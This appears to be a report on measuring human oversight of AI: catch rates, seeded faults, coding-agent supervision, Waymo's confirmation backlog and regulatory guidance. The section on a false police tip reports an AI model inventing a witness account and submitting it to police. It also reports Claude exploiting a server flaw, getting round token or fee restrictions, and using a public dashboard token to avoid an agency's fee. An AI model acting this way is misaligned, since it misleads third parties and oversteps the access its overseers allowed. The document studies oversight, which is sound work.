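Manual capacity should measure the results operators can achieve by hand, not the number of changes they can make. Suppose the software makes 40 changes an hour across the utility's twelve tanks, and operators can make only 10 by hand. If those 10 changes keep the level in all twelve tanks between 2 and 4 metres, manual capacity is 100 percent, though the electricity bill will be higher. If they keep only six tanks in range, it is 50 percent.

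The list of shared dependencies matters more than their number. The tank's optimiser needs the level sensor, the site's power, the login server and a cloud connection. An operator who overrides it from the control-room screen also needs the first three, and losing any of them could stop both the software and the override. An operator who reads a mechanical gauge and uses a switch wired to the pump's motor shares only the power with the optimiser.

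### A low override rate with two possible meanings

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations in a month and people override 50 of them. An audit finds that 200 of the recommendations were wrong and that people overrode 20 of those.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Correct recommendations | 30 | 9,770 | 9,800 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

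The override rate is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.5 percent. The catch rate is 20 out of 200, or 10 percent, and the false override rate is 30 out of 9,800, or about 0.3 percent.

Only 20 of the 50 overrides (40 percent) were right. Overriding still does more good than harm if each useful override prevents more than one and a half times the harm that a needless one causes. The bigger problem is that people accepted 180 wrong recommendations.

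Without the audit, a manager would know only that the override rate was 0.5 percent. Very different situations produce the same figure:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good software and a careful reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| The example above | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| A reviewer who overrides one in 200 at random | 200 | 1 on average | 199 |

A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. If the rate falls to 0.25 percent after an update, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations. Setting a target for overrides would make the rate even harder to interpret, because reviewers can meet the target by rejecting harmless recommendations.

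To find all 200 errors, the auditor would have to check all 10,000 recommendations, which takes 833 hours at five minutes each. Checking all 50 overrides and a random sample of 1,000 accepted recommendations takes about 88 hours. In the example, the sample would contain about 18 errors. Allowing for chance, the auditor would estimate that people catch between about 7 and 15 percent of errors, which is precise enough to show that they miss most of them.

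The auditor should not know which recommendations people accepted, and needs better information than those people had, such as what happened afterwards. An auditor with only the same information may miss the same errors, and the catch rate will then look too high.

### Seeded faults

An audit of real errors works badly when errors are rare. If only two of a month's 10,000 recommendations are wrong, the catch rate can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Testers can avoid this problem by adding known errors, called seeded faults, and measuring the share that people find and correct.

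At the tank, a seeded fault could be a recommendation to fill to 4.3 metres, which would cause an overflow. It appears on the operator's screen like any other recommendation, but a separate block stops it from reaching the controller even if the operator approves it. The utility must test this block first. When the software controls the tank directly, there is no approval step, so the tester can show a false command on a simulator, or replay one on a copy of the live display, and time how long the operator takes to notice.

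If people catch 10 of 100 seeded faults, the catch rate is 10 percent, with a margin for chance of about 6 to 17 percent. The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors there were, a method that software testers have long used to estimate undiscovered bugs:

estimated real errors = real errors caught ÷ catch rate for seeded faults

In the example, 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200, which agrees with the audit. But the estimate is accurate only if seeded faults are as hard to spot as real ones. If the tester uses obvious faults and people catch half of them, the formula gives 20 ÷ 0.50 = 40 real errors, which is 160 too few. The best seeded faults are copies of real errors from past incidents, including subtle ones. A target of 3.8 metres just before heavy rain would be harder to spot than one of 4.3 metres.

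Seeding faults to test reviewers can also make them more alert than usual. Adding 100 faults to 10,000 recommendations that contain two real errors makes errors about 50 times as common, and people tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Spreading the faults over a year would reduce this effect, but the test would probably still overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. Airports face the same problem when they test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

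Operators may also mistake a real fault for a seeded one, so they should respond to both in the same way and learn only afterwards which it was. Managers should avoid using the results to punish individuals, or staff may start warning one another about seeded faults.

### How people supervise coding agents

The largest published body of data on how people supervise AI in ordinary work comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands to write software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including those through its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval.

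Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about 10 times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In about 32 percent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more of their input.

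The study doesn't report how many of the agent's actions were wrong, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from it. The same gap affects the 93 percent approval rate for coding agents' permission requests reported in Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion*. If 14 percent of those requests were wrong, users who rejected only 7 percent would have missed at least half of the wrong ones, even though they look far more attentive than the reviewers in the worked example, who rejected 0.5 percent.

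At Anthropic, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. At the Fadhili gas plant, a similar drop could have meant either steadier control or fading operator skill. The higher success rate at Anthropic suggests steadier control, although Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

Longer turns can delay the discovery of mistakes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A user who checks only when the agent stops could then find a mistake 45 minutes late. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that much of it came from how people used the agent. An organisation that counts only the permissions in each release would miss this kind of function growth,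 so it would also need to log which actions ran without approval.

Anthropic also examined a sample of 998,481 actions from other companies' use of its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible.

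Based on these findings, Anthropic argues against rules that require people to approve every action, because they would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but others agree. The software developer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software handles approvals. He also points out that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of cases. Catch rates therefore need to be measured for both the automatic reviewer and the people who are supposed to notice what it misses.

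These results may not apply to physical plants, where an operator cannot recover water that has already run downhill. Programmers, by contrast, can test code before releasing it and can usually restore an earlier version.

### Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco tested how much work the people supporting an AI could handle at once. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride across the city, some in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

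Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power cut. The power cut also caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

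Waymo does not say how many requests there were, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited. A queue can build quickly. Suppose ten people each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but if 30 arrive, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Staff who coped with a smaller outage could therefore fall far behind in a large one, and operators could not foresee this from average figures.

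Here the software was asking people for help, rather than people choosing to override it. The measure of manual capacity still applies because the cars depended on human answers that arrived too slowly. Waymo had set up the confirmations early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. It later said it was refining them to suit its current scale, so the fleet had apparently grown too large for the existing process.

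Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. The same event could therefore increase the cars' need for help and make it harder for them to request it. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, so it is unclear how much the lost connections contributed.

Waymo did override the whole fleet. It paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. To prevent a repeat, it began giving the cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also planned to improve its emergency procedures.

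Fewer requests would shorten the queue, and a four-way stop is a routine manoeuvre that may not need a person's approval. But cutting requests also removes a check, and Waymo has not published how often the people answering them stopped a car from making a mistake. The change loses little if they caught one error in 10,000 requests, but if they caught one in 50, Waymo should have fixed the staffing first.

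### A false police tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Waymo's problem was visible within hours, but in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a wrong action by one of its models had gone unnoticed for more than two months.

The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in a police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the dates:

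| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip at 11:27 p.m. | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it. | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police, by the police's account. | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report. | 83 |

Anthropic shared the finding on 8 October, according to its own note. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A spam filter had prevented harm without any person overriding the system.

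Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A list of unapproved action types might have revealed this gap before the test if it had separated forms that only search a site from forms that send information to someone.

Even a careful list of permitted actions can understate what an agent will do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. In one, according to Bot Mutiny, a state agency charged a fee to query its database, and Claude Mythos 5 avoided it by using a token from the agency's public dashboard. An organisation should therefore count action types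 from logs of what the software did, and investigate any that it did not anticipate when it set the permissions.

Anthropic says that the cases it has found so far had minimal impact in the real world. An average discovery time also covers only the errors that people have found. If an agent makes ten mistakes, and people find seven within a day but still haven't found the other three after 90 days, the average for the known mistakes is under a day, which makes detection look better than it is. A better measure is the share of all mistakes found within a fixed time, here 70 percent within a day. The organisation would need an audit or seeded faults to calculate this, because it doesn't know how many mistakes it has missed.

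Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked all the described cases in testing. This check is useful, but the engineers already knew those cases, so it is weak evidence that the tools would block new ones. A stronger test would have someone outside the team introduce faults the engineers haven't seen. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's openness but said the disclosure showed the need for independent verification.

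### What official texts ask for

Governments have begun to ask for human control of AI, but they have mostly not asked anyone to measure it. CISA and its partner agencies issued the most specific guidance for operational technology in December 2025. It warns about skill erosion and advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

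Owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as a minimum level of accuracy or safety for the AI's output. Under the guidance, owners choose the numbers themselves. A threshold is useful only if the fallback can handle the workload, so owners should plan the threshold and the manual capacity together. If staff can do 60 percent of the work with the AI off, the plan must specify what happens to the other 40 percent.

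CISA also suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses. This should raise the catch rate, because an operator who listens to the pump has a source of information that the software cannot corrupt. CISA's claim that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies is more doubtful because, as Bainbridge argued, someone who only approves a computer's decisions gets little practice in making them.

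The guidance is voluntary, and its section on testing covers the AI but not the people. It advises owners to test the AI on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems that are not in production, and only then in the plant. It also advises them to track how well the AI performs. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, the targets are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and 10 percent better equipment effectiveness. None of these targets concerns how well staff could manage without the AI, although that matters less for software that only recommends maintenance.

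Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. A separate article requires organisations that use such AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

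High-risk AI includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An optimiser that only saves money may fall outside this definition, even if staff have come to depend on it. This gap is serious because many of the systems in the earlier cases began as ways to save energy or effort and then gained functions.

The EU AI Act requires suppliers to test high-risk AI against its rules, including Article 14 on human oversight. But it does not require the customer's own night shift to complete a timed takeover, or set a minimum share of errors that operators must catch. A supplier could show that its own engineers can stop the system, but that is little evidence that a customer's operators could do so three years later.

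The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set its requirements to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies should check the current legal text before relying on these dates.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations have ways of disengaging or deactivating an AI system that does not perform as intended, and that they assess their processes for human oversight. It doesn't specify a drill or a pass mark.

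NERC's reliability standards come closer to a real test, although they were not written for AI. Under EOP-008-2, grid operators must have a plan for losing their main control centre and test it every year. They must record how long the transfer takes and run the backup for at least two continuous hours. A backup centre normally uses the same kind of software as the main one, so operators can pass while relying on that software throughout. A grid company could close that gap by switching off the optimiser on a simulator for part of the exercise and recording how much of the work its operators could still do.
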